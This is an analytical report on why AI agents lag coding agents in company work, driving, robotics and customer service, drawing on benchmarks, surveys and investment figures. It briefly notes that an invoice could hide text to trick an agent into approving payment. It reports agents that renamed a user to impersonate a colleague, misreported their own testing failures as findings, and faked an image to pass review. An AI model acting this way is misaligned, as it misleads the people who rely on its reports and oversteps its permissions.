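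The contract, in the legal department's files, gives a rate of $30, so the bill looks $400 too high. A later amendment, in a different folder, raised the rate by 3% to $30.90, which reduces the excess to $40. But the site manager has since agreed by email to round the rate up to $31, which makes the bill correct. The contract requires changes to be signed, so strictly the email doesn't count, but the factory has an unwritten practice of honouring such emails because reliable cleaners are hard to find.

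The agent also has to confirm the 400 hours from the site's timesheets. It therefore needs permission to read several departments' records and to enter a payment in the accounting system. Each permission brings a risk. An agent that can search the manager's email for a cleaning rate can also find messages about a colleague's illness, and a dishonest supplier could hide text in an invoice to trick the agent into approving it. Many companies also stop any one employee from both approving and making a payment, and have to work out how that rule applies to software.

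Someone then has to check whether the agent got it right. A program can check that 400 times $31 is $12,400, but not whether the email counts. The site manager could answer, but asking about every invoice would use up much of the time the agent saves. The supplier will probably complain if the agent wrongly withholds $40, but a wrong payment of $40 might go unnoticed.

### Why one company's knowledge doesn't help the next

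A general model learns from its training what a contract amendment is, but not whose emails count as one at a particular factory, because that was never in the training data. A developer who gets an agent working there will learn some things that help with the next customer, such as how to operate a common accounting program. Knowing the factory's habits won't help at a hospital, which has its own. Customers may also forbid the developer to train on their records, which can keep even the useful lessons from being used for other customers.

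Companies all over the world share programming languages and code libraries. A company's codebase also records many of the company's own conventions where an agent can read them, and its tests define part of what counts as correct. Coding agents still run into unwritten rules, which may be one reason Naam's figures for internal work at OpenAI and Google were so far below the benchmarks.

Nobody has to train a model on a company's habits if someone writes them down, because the model can read them during the task. New employees arrive without this knowledge too, and pick it up by asking colleagues. The difficulty is that each company has to collect its own rules and can't share the cost with others. A simple formula for the yearly gain is

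gain = n · (h − a − r) − F

where n is the number of invoices, h is the cost of having a person handle one, a is the agent's cost, r is the average cost of review, and F is the yearly cost of fitting the agent to the company. Say h is $5, a is 50 cents, and a person reviews one invoice in five at $5 each, so r is $1. If F is $100,000, the company needs about 28,600 invoices a year to break even. With 100,000 invoices it gains $250,000, and with 10,000 it loses $65,000.

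### What companies report

Large companies are adopting agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. At organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond pilots in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. This fits the idea that large companies can spread fixed costs over more work, but they also have more departments in which somebody might be scaling an agent.

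Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to operating profit, about the same as in 2025. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and also called its impact significant. Yet 80% of those who use AI in their own work said it had made them more productive.

A manager can usually say whether the company uses an agent, but its effect on profit is much harder to judge because someone has to estimate what the profit would have been without it. People can also misjudge their own productivity. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on average when they could use AI, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but the experiment is still a reason to be cautious about figures like the 80%. Most of the people behind that figure were executives or senior managers, and only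 about 13% were employees without managerial duties.

Even if the 80% are right, profit may not rise. An analyst who finishes a report two hours early increases profit only if that time goes into something the company can sell or would otherwise have paid for.

Official statistics show much lower AI use than McKinsey's survey, in which almost nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. According to Eurostat, 20% of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and 55% of large ones did. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, roughly 18% of American firms used AI around the start of 2026. Most companies are small, and the official surveys count each of them. People interested in AI are also probably more likely to answer a consultancy's questionnaire about it.

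Academic studies have found weak returns, as McKinsey did. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) measured pay and hours from official records, which it linked to a survey of 25,000 Danish workers. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, but the records showed no measurable effect on pay or hours. The study covered 2023 and 2024, before companies had useful agents.

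News reports can make the results of such surveys sound worse than they are. The consultancy Deloitte polled over 3,000 executives and found that fewer than a quarter had moved 40% or more of their AI pilots into production. A September headline in The News International, *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), seems to mean that three pilots in four fail. The overall share reaching production could be well above 25%, because even a company that moved 39% of its pilots would not count towards Deloitte's figure.

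### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most quoted figure of this kind comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from an MIT Media Lab project. It claimed that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting no return. The researchers surveyed 153 business leaders, held 52 interviews and looked at more than 300 publicly described AI projects, according to a summary of the report.

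The bar for success was high. According to the Marketing AI Institute, a tool had to be in use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and the researchers looked for a financial effect six months later. A tool that saved staff an hour a day would fail this test if the company had not turned the saved time into money. The report also shifts between measures. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a passage in which 5% of integrated pilots are "extracting millions in value". That figure is a share of pilots rather than of organisations, and extracting millions is a much harder test than earning any return.

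Robert Wiblin, a podcaster who went through the report, found that 80% of the companies had never piloted a custom AI tool. A quarter of the remaining 20% reported success, which is 5% of all the companies, so most of the famous 95% are companies that never ran a pilot. If these shares refer to the 153 leaders, about 31 had run a pilot and 8 had succeeded. Allowing for chance, the true success rate of pilots could be from about 14% to 43%.

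The researchers may not have reached their number this way. LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what’s going wrong?* (2025) cites Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, who points out that the report gives the figure in one sentence without showing how they reached it. Two months after the report became famous, a group at Wharton announced that 75% of companies already had a positive return. *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) uses this contrast to argue against trusting either headline. The MIT report is reasonable evidence that few companies had a profitable custom tool by mid-2025, but not that 95% of attempts fail.

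### Coding agents in the same companies

McKinsey's survey doesn't show companies getting more from AI in coding than from their other uses of it, as they should if coding is AI's great success. Among large organisations, 31% were scaling coding agents, fewer than the 40% that were scaling agents of some kind. About a third of respondents whose companies used AI in software engineering said it had cut costs there, compared with about 41% for supply chain management and 38% for service operations. On revenue, software engineering came third, behind marketing and sales, and product development.

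Some of the return from coding may appear in other budgets. In the survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. If the sales department would have paid for that product, the saving appears in the sales budget. A company whose programmers work faster may also have them write more software instead of employing fewer of them, so its costs don't fall.

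The comparison is also limited because the questions about costs and revenue covered every kind of AI, not just agents, and a different set of respondents answered for each part of the business. Even so, the survey does not support the idea that companies have worked out how to earn a return on AI in coding but not in other work.

TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, allows a cleaner comparison of capability. It simulated a small software firm with its own code, shared files and chat program, and language models played the colleagues. The agent got 175 tasks, and programs checked its progress at set points, with some help from a language model when the output was free text.

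At first, the best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and completed 24% of the tasks. It completed 21 of the 69 software engineering tasks but only 1 of the 27 in administration and finance, though many of the latter, such as collecting figures from several documents, would be easier for people than programming. It did slightly better at project management than at software engineering. In one task, the agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask, so it renamed another user to match. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, later completed 30% of the tasks.

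### Missing information or missing ability

An agent processing an invoice can fail because it never found the relevant email, or because it found the email and drew the wrong conclusion. CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark released in 2025 by researchers at the software company Salesforce, helps separate these causes. The agent works in a copy of Salesforce's customer-database software filled with invented records. It does 19 kinds of task in sales, service and pricing, and a program usually compares its answer with a known one. The best agents succeeded about 58% of the time when the request contained everything they needed, but only 35% when they had to get some details by asking a simulated user.

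Missing information therefore lowered the agents' success rate by about 23 percentage points, but they still failed 42% of the time when nothing was missing. The banking test described earlier showed the same pattern. These results are for older models, but they suggest that in 2025 and early 2026, an agent could have performed poorly even with perfect access to a company's records.

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks that require almost no searching for information. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the files, and other professionals compared the model's output with a person's without knowing which was which. GPT-4o matched or beat the person 12.4% of the time. GPT-5 reached 38.8%, and GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*. These scores show how well a model can do when someone has already found the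 contract, the amendment and the email for it, although finding them is a large part of the job in a real accounts department.

The Remote Labor Index is much harder, although it also supplies the brief and the files. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, video, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

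Freelancers are outsiders, so these projects depend relatively little on unwritten company rules, and the low scores must mostly reflect a lack of ability. Some of that ability is specialised, however, so an agent that can't draw a convincing engagement ring may still be good at handling invoices.

Unlike in coding, agents are also no less likely to succeed at these projects when the work takes a person longer. They can finish some long jobs in minutes and fail at short ones such as transcribing music, so a company can't pick suitable work for an agent just by choosing tasks that a person can do quickly.

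The average project was worth $600, and the evaluators capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every attempt reached the cap, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the freelancer's fee. Most attempts cost less than that, so the actual figure would be lower, but neither figure includes the cost of finding the one acceptable result among six.

### Testing AI on real jobs

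Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks each from its own office work, such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and a Google account. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece. If a task had ten criteria and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all ten in about one attempt in 75.

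Most of the mistakes were errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart. A new employee could have asked a colleague for an opinion on the chart, but the test didn't allow that.

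In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next generation and four other models, and again none met Epoch's standard for employees. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". The claim and the test results can both be true, because a model may do well on a typical spreadsheet or slide deck and still fall short on research at a particular organisation.

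Epoch's test makes progress look slower than it is because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. AI had failed all three tasks that an Epoch researcher tried in an earlier version of the exercise.

Other tests more closely resemble processing an invoice. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include one for accounting, with work spread over accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. A related benchmark, APEX-Agents, tests agents on banking, law and consulting tasks that take a professional several hours. The best score was 24% in January 2026, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has since reached 75.5% on a revised version. Mercor also recruits experts to produce training data for AI labs, so it benefits when labs try to improve on tests like these.

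How a test is graded can change which model looks best. Agents' Last Exam turns real projects from 55 occupations into tasks that a program can score. In results quoted in the newsletter *AI #172*, Fable 5 performed about as well as GPT-5.5 but cost about four times as much per task. When people judged freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 succeeded two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5. The tasks differ, so grading may not fully explain the gap, but a company that relied only on the automatic scores could have rejected the better model.

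### Capability, use and return compared

The available measures of capability have risen much more than those of use, and the measure of return hasn't moved:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: OpenAI's models match or beat a professional | 38.8% (GPT-5) | 70.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index: projects a client would accept | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
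| APEX-Agents: long professional tasks | 24% (January 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026, revised test) |
| Large organisations scaling agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Respondents reporting any effect on operating profit | About the same (2025) | 37% (2026) |

Part of the difference comes from timing. McKinsey finished its survey on June 8, months before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out, so respondents were describing results from weaker models. The profit question is also too coarse to show some increases, since a company where AI added 1% to profit in 2025 and 3% in 2026 would count the same both times.

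A company's routine can also stay the same for a while as an agent's scores rise. If the agent's reports go from 30% to 65% of the required standard, an employee still has to check and repair each one. The company saves much more once the employee can stop checking most of them. Hong and colleagues expect AI's economic effect to grow as more tasks reach that point, as the chart-making task did.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, rates the newest models more highly than Epoch's results might suggest. He says they almost match most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. The factory's accounts clerk knows about the email from spending some of the day on the phone to the site manager.

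### What companies buy to close the gap

Connectors are programs that let an agent read and change records in a company's systems without clicking through the screens. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a common format that Anthropic published in 2024. A connector can fetch a contract and its amendment if the company has sorted out who may see them, but it can't fetch a rule that nobody wrote down.

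Agents are also getting better at using ordinary screens, which makes connectors less essential. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its speed, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that speed and failure rate, an agent is still a poor way to look up a single figure such as a cleaning rate.

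Companies can also pay for a practice environment, a copy of their systems where an agent can approve a thousand invoices without moving any money. The labs' spending on such environments suggests that they help to train general models, but the expense is harder for a single company to justify. Barber and Denain give a price of $300,000 for a good replica of Slack. At that price, and with the $3.50 saved per invoice in the example above, a company would need about 86,000 invoices to recover the cost of the copy. It would also need someone to supply the right answers.

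Experts can write those down as a rubric, a list of what a good result must contain. For the invoice, the rubric might require the agent to find the latest rate, compare the hours with the timesheets and ask about any unsigned change. Writing it forces the company to state its unwritten rules, which may be useful even if the company never trains a model. But someone still has to grade each result against the rubric. Human grading is expensive and often delays evaluations of open-ended work, so RAND tested five ways of using language models to do it.

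The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to grade projects in the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched the human one. On two newer models, however, the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of projects, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a company could use such a judge to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether to let either one work unsupervised.

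A critic can also be useful before the work is finished. The center had a second agent review each project as a demanding client would and send it back for changes. The center reports that this improved the results but doesn't say by how much.

Changing the routine around the agent has the strongest statistical link with profit. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6% had fundamentally redesigned some workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. At the factory, site managers might enter every agreed rate in one shared register, so that neither a person nor an agent has to search for emails.

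Those shares imply that about 16% of the organisations that redesigned workflows were among the most successful, compared with about 2% of those that didn't. The difference is large, but roughly five in six of the organisations that redesigned workflows still weren't in the top group. The survey also can't show whether redesigning workflows caused the success. A company already making money from AI has more reason to reorganise around it, and a well-run company may be better at both.

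The same problem affects MIT NANDA's advice to buy from outside partners. BigDATAwire reports that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. But companies may buy ready-made tools for standard jobs and build their own for unusual jobs, where projects would fail more often no matter who built the tools.

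## Other explanations: the size and timing of spending, the standard required, and slow adoption

Costly trials, unreliable checks and missing data could explain why all four areas have lagged behind coding, but so could other factors. Coding may have received more money, or received it at a better time. People might expect less of a coding assistant than of a driverless car, and companies might be slow to adopt even very good technology. Also, anyone who looks for areas that lagged will find some difficulty in each, whether or not it caused the lag.

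### Whether coding got more money

Venture capital figures suggest that driving received more investment than coding before coding pulled ahead, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the size of the investment explained the gap. According to *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), AI companies in mobility and autonomous vehicles attracted $147.4 billion from 2012 to 2022, more than those in any other industry. IT infrastructure and hosting, the category that includes developers of general models, had attracted only about $99 billion by the end of 2023, and some of that went to companies that mainly store or process data.

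The order has since reversed. Investors put almost $157 billion into IT infrastructure and hosting in 2024 and 2025, more than mobility received in eleven years. Spending by individual AI companies has grown just as steeply. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent that much about every four days. General Motors' $10 billion for Cruise is therefore small compared with an AI lab's budget today, but it was very large compared with Anthropic's in 2023.

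Venture capital is only part of the total. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, and Tom's Hardware put their plans for 2026 at $725 billion. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, also provided $13 billion of Waymo's $16 billion round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). One of the clearest figures for coding alone is the over $6.7 billion that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has raised since March 2024, according to 智东西's *再融200亿！全球最贵AI编程独角兽诞生，三华人创业，超越Cursor* (2026).

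| Recipient | Sum | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility and autonomous vehicles | $147.4 billion | 2012–22 | Venture capital, for much more than robotaxis |
| Waymo | $16 billion | February 2026 | One funding round |
| Humanoid robots | Nearly $12 billion | 2026, to late November | Venture capital |
| Cognition | Over $6.7 billion | March 2024 to December 2026 | All its funding rounds |
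| IT infrastructure and hosting | $109.3 billion | 2025 | Venture capital, including general model developers |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $410 billion | 2025 | Capital spending for every purpose |

Whether total spending on coding has now overtaken spending on driving depends on how one divides the shared spending. If it is divided by use, 36% of the four companies' 2025 spending would have to count towards coding to match the $147.4 billion for mobility. That share is surely too high, because the same data centres also run search, advertising and cloud storage, but even 10% would be $41 billion in a single year. The alternative is to count the whole cost of a model towards every use that depends on it, since a coding agent needs the entire model. By that method, far more has been spent on coding than on driving, but exactly as much has been spent on customer service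 and office agents, which use the same models and have still lagged.

Much of the investment in AI coding also arrived after the progress it is supposed to explain. Cognition raised $21 million in March 2024, the month it first showed Devin. Around nine-tenths of its total funding came in three rounds in 2026, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion*. By then the best models had been solving about three-quarters of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for months.

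The pattern at Anthropic is similar. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). Mowshowitz found a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, so customers were covering the company's running costs even as its computing bill grew about fourfold a year. The company also reports very large losses, but Mowshowitz attributes the one for that half-year to accounting for the increased value of its shares and of notes that convert into them. In coding, revenue from useful products paid for better ones, whereas robotaxi investors had to fund a decade of development before there were many passengers.

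The size of investment is a better explanation for robots. Humanoid companies raised most of their money within the past two years, and their total funding is small compared with that of general AI. But this doesn't explain the gap between robots' progress in walking and in handling objects.

The labs' own priorities are harder to rule out as an explanation. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices a customer would pay. An AI lab that improves its coding agent speeds up its own research, which an agent that handles refunds doesn't do. If labs therefore bought many more practice tasks for coding than for customer service, some of coding's faster progress would be due to that extra effort rather than to customer service being harder. The labs don't publish how they divide their spending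 on practice tasks.

### Money spent before today's models existed

Self-driving cars may have received plenty of money, but too early. Most of the $147.4 billion was invested before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and companies spent much of it on methods they later replaced.

If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by 30% a year, a dollar spent in 2017, the middle of the OECD's period, bought what 4 cents buys in 2026. If investors had spent the whole $147.4 billion in 2017, it would have bought what about $6 billion buys in 2026, half of what humanoid companies raised in 2026. The 30% is only an illustration, and some of what the early money paid for, such as maps and the experience of running a service, has kept its value. Still, if costs fell anywhere near that fast, the industry's early waste is a poor guide to what a dollar buys now.

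Waymo's recent growth is consistent with this, but it has two other possible explanations. The early spending may have worked but taken a long time to produce results. Waymo was already carrying the public without drivers in part of Phoenix in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Waymo also has more to spend now. Counting its loan, it raised almost twice as much in 2026 as in its three previous rounds together. That much extra money should increase rides even if each dollar achieves no more than before.

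Late starters would provide a cleaner test, because a new company should be able to catch up cheaply if modern models have made most of the old spending unnecessary. None has yet. Baidu and Pony.ai, which have large services in China, both began work on self-driving before 2017. Tesla has bet more heavily than Waymo on learning from recorded driving. It is still far behind Waymo in unsupervised miles but is growing quickly, so this evidence could change within a year or two.

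Timing doesn't explain the slower progress in customer service or company agents, because their developers had the same models in the same years as developers of coding tools. For robots, timing is mostly a reason to withhold judgment, because nobody can yet judge what the money raised in 2026 will achieve.

### What changes when nobody checks

A coding assistant can be wrong half the time and still be worth having. Say a job takes a person h minutes, checking the AI's attempt takes v minutes, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. If the person checks every attempt and redoes the failures from scratch, the average time saved is

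saving = q·h − v

If a change to a program takes three hours to write and 20 minutes to review, an AI that succeeds half the time saves an average of 70 minutes. A driver supervising a car has to watch the road for the whole trip, so checking takes as long as driving, and the car saves the driver no time even if it never makes a mistake. Driver assistance may make a trip safer or less tiring, but it doesn't free the driver to do anything else.

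Failures cost more when nobody checks the work. If handing over a job saves an amount s and an unnoticed failure costs L, handing it over pays on average only when the chance of failure is below s/L. A robotaxi that saves $10 of a driver's time on each ride, and whose serious crashes cost $1 million each, must have fewer than one such crash per 100,000 rides. A rough prototype of a program might save $150 and cost $300 if it turns out to be useless, so it would be worthwhile at any failure rate below 50%. Unreviewed code in a bank's payment system would need a failure rate much closer to the robotaxi's. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Dexory, drew the same distinction, telling Lichtenberg that a chatbot's mistake stays on a screen until a person acts on it, while a robot's mistake could kill somebody.

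Among systems that a person supervises, driving was ahead of coding for years. A Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered itself across most of the United States in 1995, and Tesla released Autopilot in 2015, about six years before programmers could try GitHub Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant based on a large language model. Tesla's 1.74 million subscriptions show that a supervised driving aid can also sell well.

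Coding without supervision had a much worse start. When Cognition introduced Devin in 2024 as the first AI software engineer, at $500 a month, outside testers gave it 20 real tasks and it completed 3, according to 虎嗅网's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026). Reviewing its work could take more effort than it saved. Cognition then bought what was left of Windsurf, which makes a code editor that keeps the programmer in charge, and began to present Devin as a way to get rid of chores. The test was small, and the models behind Devin have improved greatly since. The number of Devin's changes that customers accepted each day nearly doubled between September and December 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many of those changes a person had read first.

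At Google, engineers approve the code that AI writes. A Waymo car in California completes about 25 rides for each time it stops and signals for help. Driverless taxis therefore need a person to step in less often than most AI-written code does.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks such comparisons flatter Waymo. He counts three groups of people who keep its cars going: customer service staff, remote workers who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open. Waymo replied, in a column carried by ArcaMax, that people only choose between options the software offers and can't drive the car remotely. Both descriptions can be accurate. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make a profit.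 That rate is also a sensible way to compare robotaxis with coding agents.

The difference in standards is also consistent with results in customer service, where AI that suggests replies to staff has shown clearer gains than AI that answers alone. It is less consistent with results in robotics. Carmakers sent their humanoids away because the robots were too slow, too inaccurate and too expensive, and these would have been problems even under a lower standard.

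The required standard affects when a system becomes useful, which is separate from how fast it improves. METR's figures for Tesla's driving software are noisy, but they suggest that driving improved more slowly than coding even with a person at the wheel to catch mistakes.

### Slow adoption

Another possibility is that AI has progressed well enough in these areas but people have been slow to use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effect on society more than AI's capabilities will. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But better models don't remove the need to redesign jobs, rewrite rules and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

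Two of the three had made a related argument in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote that adoption trails invention by decades in work where safety matters. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in its developer's tests but did much worse in hospitals. This suggests that slow adoption is sometimes sensible. A hospital that held back would have looked resistant to change, when the real problem was the developer's inflated test results.

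If slow adoption were the main cause of the slower progress, capability in the four areas should be well ahead of use. Company agents fit this pattern best, since their test scores have risen much faster than their use or their effect on profit. Self-driving cars fit it in part. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to them "despite their being safer than humans". Waymo's injury record supports the claim that they are safer, but its record on deaths is still too short to show this. Robots don't fit, because the carmakers that gave up on humanoids had been eager to use them.

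Coding doesn't fit the theory well, because programmers changed how they work within about two years. But they may be unusual customers, since they can install a new tool in minutes, judge it the same day, and undo its changes.

Besides slow adoption, Kapoor and colleagues point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. Their medical example combines both explanations. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Regulators require trials because there is no quicker way to find out whether a drug works, so the delay is also a problem of slow and expensive verification. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask how to make it faster, for example by doing more of the testing on computers.

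Brooks uses historical examples in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* to argue that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Work on the operating system Unix began in 1969. Linux, a free system modelled on it, appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987 and first rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012. He says Waymo is licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the cars in the city.

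Coding agents have already spread much faster than Brooks's rule for software allows. They were opening over 40% of the pull requests on GitHub two and a half years after Devin first appeared. His rule for hardware has held up better, though Waymo is testing it. In mid-2026 Brooks expected Waymo to go from five major cities to ten by the end of the year, and thought it couldn't reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities in 2027. By late October it was in 15 cities. If that number tripled again in 2027, Waymo would be in 45, slightly short of 50, and some of the current 15 may not count as major cities by Brooks's definition.

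Brooks attributes the slow progress of robots as much to their limited capability as to the slow spread of hardware. He says no laboratory has shown a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home, and he expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036.

### Regulation, liability and the supply of cars

Regulators have slowed robotaxis in some places, but strict rules elsewhere can't explain slow growth in Arizona, which has allowed driverless cars with few restrictions since the 2010s. Companies there could have expanded as fast as their software permitted. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, yet in 2024 it gave fewer than five million rides across all its cities.

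Liability probably matters more, because it raises the standard a company sets itself. A person who uses driver assistance is usually still responsible for a crash, and a business that accepts a change from a coding agent usually has to deal with the bugs. When a car has no driver, the operator can't pass the responsibility on to one. Cruise lost its California permits over a single crash, so other companies have good reason to expand slowly, even if their cars are already safer than human drivers on average.

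Cars also have to be built, whereas a coding company can run another thousand agents by renting more chips. Money alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since if a robotaxi costs $100,000, Waymo's February round would pay for 160,000, 40 times the number in its San Francisco licence. Factories, depots and charging points take longer to arrange than funding. But a shortage of cars wasn't the main limit in the summer of 2026, when Waymo's California fleet drove more miles without giving more rides.

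### Choosing cases because they lagged

This report covers driving, robots, customer service and company agents because they disappointed people. Choosing them this way makes it easy to find an explanation that fits all four, especially one with several parts. Suppose costly trials, hard checking and missing data each independently affected a random half of all domains and had no effect on progress. Seven in eight domains would still have at least one of these difficulties, and there would be about a 59% chance that any four slow domains all did. The presence of such difficulties in all four domains is therefore weak evidence that they caused the delay.

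Experiments within one field are more convincing than comparisons between fields, because the choice of field can't distort them. For example, the same kinds of robot got better at handling objects when researchers found ways to simulate it.

A fair sample would include every use of AI that had received more than some fixed sum by, say, 2020, whether or not it had succeeded. People who didn't know how each use had turned out would rate the cost of its trials, the difficulty of checking its output and the data already available. Researchers would then compare those ratings with later progress. The sample would include healthcare and biotechnology. The OECD found that venture investment in AI companies there rose from about $8 billion in 2019 to $25 billion in 2021, fell to about $12 billion in 2023, and recovered to $20 billion in 2025. Researchers would have to divide this category, since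 a program that reads X-rays can learn from old images with known diagnoses, while a new drug needs a clinical trial.

Protein structure prediction would be an important case in such a sample because it advanced quickly even though experiments were expensive. Finding the shape a single protein folds into can take months or years in the laboratory. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as experiments could. Biologists had spent decades collecting about 170,000 known structures in a public database, so the developers could train the system without paying for those experiments. They could also check its predictions in a regular contest that uses unpublished structures. Expensive trials therefore don't have to hold a field back if other people have already run enough of them and shared the results.

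Since the late 1960s, programs have been able to check mathematical proofs written in a strict formal language. The check is nearly perfect and costs almost nothing, and a failed attempt does no damage. Yet for about 50 years, programs that searched for proofs by themselves made only slow progress on most of the mathematics that interests mathematicians. They rarely found a correct proof of anything difficult, and a system can't learn much from attempts that all fail. Progress became fast only after language models could sometimes produce a correct proof. The field also had very little funding for most of those years, which may explain part of the delay.
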